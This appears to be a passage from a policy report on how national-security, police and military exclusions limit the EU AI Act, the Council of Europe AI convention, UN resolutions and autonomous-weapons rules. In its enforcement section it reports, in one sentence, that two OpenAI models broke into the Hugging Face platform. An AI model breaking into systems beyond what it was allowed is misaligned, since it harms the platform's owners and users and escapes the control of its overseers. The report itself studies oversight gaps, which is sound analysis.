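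Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply the distinction reliably. EU law defines the two kinds of security in similar terms, and the difference rests partly on how immediate and severe a threat is, which a manufacturer cannot know when it puts a product on the market. Intelligence services also work increasingly closely with the police, so a single operation may involve both kinds of security. Civil-society groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover areas like border management.

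She is less worried about how much companies will use the exclusion. A supplier with both police and intelligence customers would have to maintain one version that complies with the Act and another for security work, which may not be profitable. This argument is plausible for general suppliers but less reassuring for companies that sell only to governments, such as the makers of the Pegasus spyware. She herself cites Pegasus as a bad precedent for governments using national security to avoid EU oversight.

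Other laws still restrict uses of AI that the Act excludes. EU data-protection law applies when an agency's system uses personal data that a company or police force first collected, according to Vogiatzoglou. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member, has no general exclusion for national security, so the intelligence service in the example could face a claim that it had violated someone's privacy. But a privacy claim comes after the surveillance and requires a claimant who knows about it, whereas the AI Act's duties to test and document a system apply before anyone uses it.

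#### How national security entered the text

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI for exclusively military purposes. The Council, which represents the member governments, added defence and national security in its negotiating position of December 2022. In January 2025 Investigate Europe, a cooperative of journalists, reported on documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. According to these documents, France insisted in November 2022 that the exclusion for security and defence had to stay, and other governments also pressed for wide exceptions for their security forces.

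The documents are good evidence of what France wanted, but it is harder to tell how much its lobbying mattered. Vogiatzoglou traces nearly identical wording to the Council's 2021 position on a separate privacy law. The Council took that position soon after the Court's two judgments. Many governments evidently wanted to regain discretion they had lost in those judgments before they negotiated the AI Act, and France may have been the most insistent member of an existing majority.

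### Exceptions for police and border bodies

Police forces and border agencies remain inside the Act, but several provisions give them lighter duties. The best known concerns real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces, without a significant delay. Article 5 bans the police from doing this in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

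- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even for these purposes, the ban applies unless a member state passes a law allowing the exception, and that law may be stricter than the Act. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also report each use to two national authorities, and the Commission publishes yearly totals without operational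 details.

This exception is much closer to the escape clause that Rosendorff and Milner recommend than to the exclusion in Article 2(3), because using it takes effort and other people find out. The three purposes are still fairly broad, and the second could justify live scanning at many large events if the approving authority accepted weak evidence of a threat. The Act requires "objective evidence or clear indications", so the limits on scanning depend largely on how strictly judges apply that standard.

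Some bans leave room for use by police and border guards without explicitly exempting them. The ban on AI that infers emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so a border guard may use such a system in an interview. The ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime applies only to predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality. Software that supports an officer's own assessment, based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, remains lawful.

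The Act also excludes foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police or courts under an international agreement, provided that the foreign country has adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. European agencies that receive the results remain answerable for how they use them.

Companies and public authorities register many high-risk systems in a public EU database, but under Article 49(4) high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. These entries also contain less information. Keeping a system's weaknesses secret is a reasonable aim, since criminals could exploit them. However, journalists and defence lawyers cannot use the database to learn that a police force has the system.

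Article 46 lets a national authority approve a high-risk system before its *conformity assessment*, the procedure for checking that it meets the Act's requirements, is complete. The grounds include exceptional reasons of public security and the protection of life and health. The approval is temporary, and the assessment must continue in the meantime. In urgent cases the police may use the system before asking for approval, provided they request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

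The remaining concession is that the amendments postponed the rules for a set of high-risk uses that includes police and border systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A separate provision, Article 111(1), covers AI in the EU's large databases for borders, visas, asylum and police cooperation.

| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live face recognition by police, with its exceptions | 2 February 2025 | No |
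| High-risk rules for new police and border systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No |
| AI in large EU databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | No |

The delay for the databases is probably the most important of these for people outside the EU. The databases hold fingerprints and facial images of travellers and asylum seekers, and if an AI component matches them wrongly, someone could be refused entry or wrongfully detained. Agencies may run such components for years before the high-risk rules apply. One argument for the delay is that many countries share these databases, and replacing part of one is slow.

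### Hungary and the Pride march

A Hungarian case shows that a government may not need the security exclusion to avoid the Act. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned public events that breach the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attend. Attending became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Budapest Pride went ahead in June despite a police ban, and the police later said they would not take action against participants.

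The government justified the law as protecting children and did not rely on national security. A peaceful march would also fall far short of the threats to a state's basic structures that the Court described in *La Quadrature du Net*. The question is therefore whether Hungary complied with the rules for police.

If the identification is real-time, Hungary's law conflicts with Article 5. Attending a banned march is not on the list of serious crimes and does not carry a four-year sentence, and the other two permitted purposes do not fit either. But the Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with a database of official photographs. The government can argue that this is identification after the event ("post" identification), which Article 5 does not ban. Civil-society lawyers reply that the process can be quick enough to identify people while they are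 still marching. The Act's definition of real-time partly supports them, because it includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention", but it does not specify how many minutes or hours count as short.

If the government is right, the high-risk rules apply instead. They will require approval for targeted searches for suspects and forbid untargeted police use that has no link to a criminal offence, which might well rule out searching for people who committed only a petty offence. But those rules now start in December 2027, and older systems may have until 2030 to comply. Because of the definition and the start date, Hungary could avoid the restrictions for several years even if it loses the argument about the law's purpose.

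### Who can act against a public body?

A company that violates one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a police force that does the same may face no fine. Article 99(8), as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lets each member state decide "to what extent administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities and bodies", so a government could exempt its own police from fines entirely.

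There is a case for exempting police forces from fines, since a fine only moves public money from one budget to another and taxpayers bear the loss. The EU nevertheless allows its own institutions to be fined up to €1.5 million for prohibited practices and up to €750,000 for other breaches, according to CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties*. An EU agency can therefore be fined for something that an exempt national police force could do without being fined.

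Without fines, much depends on the national authorities that can investigate a system and order a public body to stop using it. Many governments set these up late. Member states had to notify the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Some will have caught up since. This slow start was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, a change Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). Governments that missed the deadline therefore helped give their own police more time to comply, though nothing suggests that they planned this, and companies benefited too.

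The Commission's AI Office is further ahead but has little authority over police forces. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave the office sole charge of many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but excluded systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. When a police force uses a company's system, national authorities supervise that use as well. If the office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national authority must assist it.

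Enforcement since August 2026 has concentrated on companies. On 2 August the Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler interprets as a sign of active enforcement (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, Euronews was describing incidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of enforcement (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

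None of these steps tests the security exclusion, and the incidents suggest that testing it would be hard. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. If a similar failure happened in a system that an intelligence service used only for national security, the Act would not require anyone to report it and would not give the AI Office power to investigate.

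## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention oblige its parties to do?

As of late October 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first international treaty on AI, does not yet bind anyone. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, but only the European Union has ratified it. Its wording still matters because states that ratify later must accept the text almost exactly as it stands.

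### How states outside Europe shaped the text

In 2019 the Council of Europe's member governments set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) describes the options in the committee's feasibility study. An ordinary convention would impose concrete duties and give people rights, while a *framework convention* would set out broad principles and leave governments wide discretion over how to carry them out. The study listed three advantages of a framework: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, it would avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation, and more states would agree to be bound by it.

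Eleven states outside the Council of Europe joined the talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, but the hard bargaining happened in a drafting group open only to potential parties. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a January 2023 report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had requested the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the secretariat gave way because it wanted the United States to sign. The committee's chair defended the secrecy, arguing that delegates need to take positions without being quoted. Stoyanova notes that the Council of Europe has kept its negotiating papers confidential since the 1960s.

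The published drafts show what changed, but not who asked for each change. The first draft, from June 2022, covered both public and private actors. It gave people rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know that they were dealing with an AI system. It also provided for bans on systems that posed unacceptable risks. By January 2023 the drafters had removed the risk levels, and by July they had also removed the direct coverage of companies and most of the individual rights.

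Negotiators argued until the end about whether the treaty should cover private companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that an American-led effort to limit it to public bodies deadlocked the talks, and that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign. The drafting group agreed on a compromise at the last moment. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) complains that the full committee then had no time for meaningful debate. She reported on the draft as an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians that gives opinions on new treaties.

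Babická and Giacomin write in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the European Commission lobbied to exclude AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, so that the convention would match the EU AI Act. The lighter rules for companies therefore seem to come mainly from the United States and its allies, while the security exclusions had both American and European support.

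### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed twenty states and the EU as signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name.

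The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported. The EU's ratification covers only matters within its own powers, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

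All five governments that had threatened to stay out have since signed, but none has ratified. Until it ratifies, a signatory must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, which is a much lighter duty than carrying it out. So the concessions on companies have won signatures, but those governments are not yet bound by the treaty's main duties. Nobody can know whether they would have signed a stricter text. Six other states that took part in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed even this one.

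### "Shall apply" and "shall address"

Under Article 3, each party "shall apply" the convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors "acting on their behalf". The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) counts government contractors and privately run public services among these private actors. For all other private actors, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. If a city hires a company to rank applicants for social housing with AI, the state must apply the convention to that system, but it need only address the risks and impacts when the company sells the same software to private landlords.

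Where parties apply the convention, they must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and risk management. If a system could significantly affect human rights, these measures must ensure that it is documented and that the people affected can complain. For example, a rejected applicant for social housing should get enough information to contest the decision. These duties could make a real difference in a country that has no similar ones.

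Most of the convention's obligations require a party only to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters explain that existing laws can be enough, and that non-binding administrative guidance may also count. A government with good laws on discrimination and data protection might ratify the convention and change very little.

The duty to "address" risks is even looser. According to the explanatory report, a government must take some measures rather than merely acknowledge the risks, but those measures can be voluntary and need not include new legislation. Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Babická and Giacomin object that neither the convention nor the explanatory report defines the second option. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish.

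So far the Dutch database contains three such declarations. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures but hasn't described them. The EU will apply the chapters through the AI Act, so its promise depends on a law it can amend. Two months after ratifying, the EU postponed that law's main rules for high-risk systems. The delay didn't break its promise, because the convention sets no date for such rules and wasn't in force. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to choose, and none of the five that threatened to stay out has declared its choice.

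### National security, defence and research

Under the national-security clause, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. The phrase "related to" is broad. Software that an intelligence service uses to find terrorists would qualify, and a government could argue that the software it uses to recruit analysts does too.

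The national-security exemption applies "with the understanding that" these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions. The explanatory report limits the exemption to activities "if and insofar" as they relate to national security, so a dual-use system stays under the convention for its other uses. It also keeps ordinary police work under the convention, even against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. But the exemption lacks the word "exclusively", which appears in the EU AI Act's exemption. If one operation serves both the police and the security service, a government can more easily argue that it is exempt under the convention than under the Act.

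The security clause includes an understanding about international law, which another party can at least cite if a security service uses AI to spy unlawfully on journalists. The defence clause is a single sentence with no such understanding, so a party would have nothing similar to cite against an army.

The drafters took the convention's sentence on defence almost word for word from the Statute of the Council of Europe, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work. They add that international law still covers military AI. Babická and Giacomin reply that the Statute excludes subjects such as military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations, but that the organisation's human-rights law applies to armies. They point to Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states suspend some obligations in wartime. States would not need that power if the human-rights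 convention stopped applying when a war began.

The third exclusion covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It covers a laboratory that trains a face-matching model on images of volunteers, but probably not one that tests the model on commuters at a railway station. Once a system is available, the drafters expect it to comply with the convention "in principle", including in its design. Babická and Giacomin worry that this is too late, because developers may by then have built a system that violates human rights by default.

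### What does a security agency have to prove?

A government that relies on the security exemption does not have to notify anyone, keep a record or give reasons. Parties must report on how they apply the convention to public authorities and how they address risks from companies, but Ævarsdóttir notes that this duty does not cover the security exemption. Other parties may therefore never learn that a government has used it.

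The legal force of the "understanding" that national-security activities comply with international law is uncertain. It could be a condition, in which case an agency that breaks human-rights law loses the exemption and its government also breaches the AI convention. Or it could simply remind parties of duties they already have. The drafters wrote that security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, which fits either interpretation. They used firmer language elsewhere in the treaty when they clearly wanted a condition. For example, a federal state may limit its obligations "provided that" the convention applies to its central government. This difference favours the second interpretation but doesn't settle the question.

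Protection therefore has to come mostly from other human-rights treaties. All members of the Council of Europe are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. A journalist in Norway who believes that the security service has used AI to identify her sources can sue at home and then go to the European Court of Human Rights. The government would typically have to show that the surveillance was lawful, necessary and proportionate. Babická and Giacomin caution that the Court has been inconsistent about how much latitude it gives governments on national security.

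A journalist in the United States has no such court. The explanatory report refers to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that the United States has ratified. But the United States, Israel and Japan have not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee. Canada and Uruguay have, although the committee's findings are not binding in the way a court judgment is. ECNL (2023), a European centre for non-profit law, warned of this problem in a position paper during the talks, arguing that the European human-rights convention could not justify a blanket exemption in a treaty that states outside Europe were likely to ratify.

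The convention's national-security clause removes precautions such as documenting an AI system and monitoring its risks, for Norway as well as for the United States. Even in Europe, lawsuits only partly replace these precautions because, as with the AI Act's exclusion, people can sue only after the event.

### Reports, meetings and disputes

Monitoring starts within each party, which must set up or designate an independent and impartial oversight body with enough powers and resources for the task. The convention's first draft called for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on an AI system. Stoyanova describes how "authorities" later became "mechanisms" and all references to supervision and bans were removed. The explanatory report allows the overseers to sit inside a government body that supervises AI if they have sufficient distance from those they oversee,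 but it does not require distance from companies.

The Conference of the Parties, which consists of government representatives, sits above these bodies. The Council of Europe's website says its task is to determine how far parties implement the convention. The treaty's wording is more cautious. Parties "shall consult", identify problems and make recommendations. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit power to review compliance, but she thinks the power to identify problems is a sufficient basis for such reviews. Recommendations are not binding, though parties should take them into account in good faith.

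Much will depend on rules that the conference has yet to write, which will govern the format of the parties' reports. It must adopt them by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so a single government that keeps objecting could block a demanding questionnaire. The convention also does not fix how often the conference meets. The Council of Europe's secretary general convenes it when necessary and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks, so one aggrieved party cannot insist on a meeting.

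If one party accuses another of a breach, both must agree on how to settle the dispute. They can take it to the conference, which can offer only a non-binding opinion. The closest the convention comes to a sanction is allowing the conference to restrict a party's participation, but a breach of the convention alone isn't enough. The Council of Europe must first have expelled the party, or cut relations with it, over serious violations of the organisation's basic principles.

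A government can also withdraw, and more easily than under START, because it does not have to cite extraordinary events. If it objects only to the rules for companies, it can remain a party and amend its declaration.

### What the critics wanted changed

Shortly before the final negotiating session in March 2024, civil-society groups published an open letter to the negotiators. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs* reproduces its two demands, that the convention cover the public and private sectors equally and that it reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. In a letter quoted by Ævarsdóttir, activists also suggested to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that if some provisions conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself and let other countries keep their safeguards. The final text instead allows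 almost no individual reservations and gives every party the same exclusions, including parties that may never have needed them.

The Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed a narrower security clause, drafted by Ævarsdóttir. A party could restrict the convention only where its activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and respected international law. This single exception would have replaced two scope exclusions, including the separate one for defence, and a government would have had to justify each use of it as necessary. Her draft did not name anyone who could demand that justification, so the change might have mattered most in domestic courts. She also proposed investigative powers for the national oversight bodies and a stronger duty to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. None of these amendments is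 in the final treaty.

Other critics focused on the convention's qualifiers. The European network of national human-rights institutions complained about phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate". Francesca Fanucci of ECNL, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them.

Stoyanova gives the fullest reply, although she agrees that negotiators weakened the text. She argues that the treaty is abstract because it is a framework, and that abstract duties are not necessarily weaker than detailed ones. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts a system used to examine asylum claims from its high-risk rules if the system performs only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no such categories, so its general duties cover the asylum system whatever its task. These duties also take their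 content from human-rights law, which will develop as courts decide more cases about AI. Judges may also use the convention's principles to interpret older rights.

Some observers defend the result on more practical grounds. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) suggests that light oversight of companies may have been the most negotiators could get without losing governments' support. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for stronger rules, hopes the Conference of the Parties will develop the treaty, noting that similar committees helped make the organisation's conventions on data protection and cybercrime global benchmarks. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, counts the flexible principles as a strength but expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the treaty's effect.

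The framework argument is a good answer to complaints about vague principles, because a court or conference can gradually decide what "reliability" or "adequate transparency" requires. It works less well for the exclusions, because parties need not apply those principles to their security services, however much the principles develop. Defenders can reply that the convention creates no new human-rights obligations, so the exclusions take nothing away. The Conference of International NGOs, which represents civil society at the Council of Europe, argued from the same premise that if the treaty only adapts existing duties to AI, there is no reason to exempt security. Which side is right depends on whether documentation, risk assessment and testing add anything to the rights people already have. If they add little, people lose little through the exemption, but they would also lose little if states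 never signed the treaty.

The conference could narrow the security clause by recommending a strict interpretation of "national security interests". It could do much less about the defence clause, which leaves little to interpret. An amendment to either clause would take effect only once every party had accepted it, so a single government could block it.

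## How is military AI left out of agreements or only loosely bound?

Like the Council of Europe, the UN General Assembly has adopted texts on AI that leave out military uses. Several adopted since 2024 cover only the "non-military domain". Governments discuss military AI in other forums, where they have issued declarations and summit texts and have long been negotiating over autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on any binding rule specific to AI.

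### The "non-military domain"

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, without a vote. Its preamble limits it to AI systems in the non-military domain. A resolution that China sponsored a few months later, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, has the same limit.

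Neither resolution is binding, so the phrase does not release anyone from a legal duty. It matters more for the two AI bodies that the Assembly set up in August 2025 and confined to non-military matters. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who summarise the evidence on AI each year, and the other is a regular dialogue between governments. The panel can report on how often language models invent facts when they summarise medical records, but it has no mandate to study the same fault in software that summarises intelligence for a navy, even if the model is the same.

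There are reasonable arguments for excluding military AI from the work of the UN's main scientific panel on AI. The UN already has a committee for disarmament, and governments would probably refuse to give the panel military test data. With military AI excluded, governments that disagree about weapons can still support the rest of the panel's work. But because so much AI is dual use, the exclusion prevents the panel from examining some of the technology's most dangerous uses.

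The UN General Assembly took up military AI separately in December 2024, in a resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. It did not create a military counterpart to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

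### Why the declarations on military AI do not bind

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It covers a wide range of military AI, including weapons and software that helps commanders make decisions.

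The declaration is loosely worded. It uses "should" where treaties usually use "shall" to state duties. States should take "appropriate steps", such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI lawful, and senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications". Each government decides which steps are appropriate and which applications have high consequences. If a government decides that targeting software is not a high-consequence application because it only advises a human officer, the declaration gives nobody the power to overrule that decision. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped that clause.

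A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar texts. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported the first text, from The Hague in 2023, which mostly "invites" states to write their own national strategies. The 2024 Seoul summit produced a more specific *Blueprint for Action*, which calls for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI and for human control over nuclear decisions. Sixty-one states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. The United States and China did not. That text asks governments to share information about their oversight only where this is consistent with national security.

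Support fell as the texts became more specific, which Downs and colleagues might have predicted. But American policy on AI had also changed by 2026, so we can't tell from three summits whether the wording was the cause. The texts may still be useful to armies that have never thought about testing AI, but an army that already reviews its weapons can endorse every text without changing anything.

### Three standards for one drone

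Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about which of three phrases should describe the human role. A hypothetical drone illustrates how they differ.

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to circle over a 20-by-20-kilometre area for up to six hours. The drone uses software to search for mobile missile launchers and attacks anything it identifies as one. Enemy jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody can confirm a target or call the drone off.

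The American standard comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on developing and using autonomous weapons. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained in the UN talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. The commander in the example chose the area, the duration and the type of target. On the American view, that is probably enough judgment for the drone to be acceptable, provided it has been through the Pentagon's reviews and tests. A Department of Defense summary says the people who use it must also act "with appropriate care", a requirement that is also flexible.

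The working draft in the UN talks in Geneva contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" could make the standard stricter, and the draft links it to practical measures such as limits on targets, duration and area. An autonomous weapon operating for six hours might meet the standard over an empty desert but probably not over a suburb, and each army would have to judge its own context.

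The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated that demand during the November negotiations. States have never agreed on a definition, and "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", but the ICRC attaches specific requirements to it. It wants limits on where, how long and against what a weapon may operate, as well as human supervision with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off. A drone whose control link is jammed would probably fail the supervision requirement alone. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

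The table applies each standard to four versions of the drone. These are plausible interpretations, and a government lawyer could contest several of them.

| Version of the drone | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Geneva draft) | "Meaningful human control" (as the ICRC uses it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each launcher | Allowed, without special senior review | Allowed | Allowed |
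| The drone chooses; an operator watches and can stop it | Allowed after senior review | Probably allowed | Probably allowed away from civilians |
| No radio link, six hours, empty desert | Allowed after senior review | Arguable | Probably forbidden |
| No radio link, six hours, near a town | Not ruled out by the phrase itself | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

The ordinary law of war would still apply to the American drone in the last row. A commander may not launch an attack that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the directive permits. The disagreement is over whether autonomous weapons need a further rule that applies before the outcome of a particular attack is known.

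These differences also matter between allies. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners use three policy formulations, including Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement". Two armies in one operation could therefore launch the same type of drone under different standards.

### The Pentagon's exclusions and its waiver

The directive also requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it and again before the Pentagon fields it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a working group gathers information for these officials, but the officials make the decision.

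Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. Neither do certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack. These exemptions make some sense, since a ship's crew under fire from dozens of missiles has no time to approve each shot.

The Department of Defense also excludes some systems from the directive, including mines, unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive would therefore cover a small drone that dropped a grenade on a truck, but not an AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid and chose which substations to shut down. Other Pentagon rules and the law of war may cover the cyberattack. But the directive requires neither human judgment nor senior review for autonomous hacking, which AI models now do well.

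The deputy secretary of defense can waive a required senior review "in cases of urgent military need", though a legal review must still take place. If a war began while a drone designed to hunt missile launchers was awaiting approval, the deputy secretary could let the army use it at once. The developers would still be expected to test it, but no senior panel would have to confirm that the software could tell a missile launcher from a fuel lorry.

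The waiver is tighter than the EU AI Act's security exclusion because a named official has to sign it and can be blamed if the drone kills civilians. But the Pentagon judges the urgency of its own need. The directive gives foreign governments and injured civilians no way to challenge that judgement, and the Pentagon could also change the directive.

#### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The January 2023 text replaced one from 2012 and kept its central phrase, as the Arms Control Association noted. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the order. He feared the revision might speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit human judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) listed six questions for Hegseth to answer by 26 June, including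 how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the revision. The memorandum reportedly gave it about ninety days, until roughly 3 September. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, reported that an update had been confirmed but could not tell whether it was the one Trump had ordered or the earlier one, so its report is weak evidence either way. A 2023 statute requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within thirty days of changing the directive, but the notice need not be public.

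Some senators want to put the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law so that a defence secretary cannot drop it alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what this judgment would look like. The bill would, however, require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. This might restrain the Pentagon more than the standard itself, because Congress would have the facts about those incidents.

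### When the definition does the excluding

A ban on "lethal autonomous weapons" covers only weapons that meet its definition. UN guidance, quoted in a report on the Geneva conference by the legal news service JURIST, describes them as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The launcher-hunting drone seems to fit. But its owner could argue that a human identified the target when programmers loaded pictures of launchers into the software, and that the drone only found examples. The Geneva working draft reduces this problem by covering systems that "identify and/or select" targets, so an army could not exempt a system by having a human do one of the two tasks.

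China offered a much narrower definition in a 2018 position paper. It listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- its effects are indiscriminate;
- it learns from its surroundings and may develop beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon has to meet all five criteria, the drone falls outside the definition as long as its software does not learn in flight. Nearly anything an army would want to buy also falls outside it, because a weapon that nobody can stop is dangerous to its own side. China could therefore support a ban on these weapons and give up very little.

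A later Chinese paper proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Many governments that want a treaty also favour a two-tier approach. A narrow definition of "unacceptable" does less harm if states have real duties for the weapons in the second tier, but the Chinese proposal leaves those duties vague.

Even a broad definition usually doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people. If a program lists a hundred buildings and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, a human has officially selected the targets. The program is not a weapon, so it falls outside the American directive and most treaty proposals.

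The Pentagon's definitions distinguish autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need updating and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement is partly about engineering, because autonomy comes in degrees and a weapon may change mode during a mission. But a state that already owns a weapon has an interest in a definition that excludes that weapon.

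### What Geneva decided in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its Seventh Review Conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The governments did not decide whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding text, and JURIST reports that they will do so only after the drafting ends.

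The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. JURIST names the United States and Russia as the major opponents of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The American delegation preferred non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper, Russia said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

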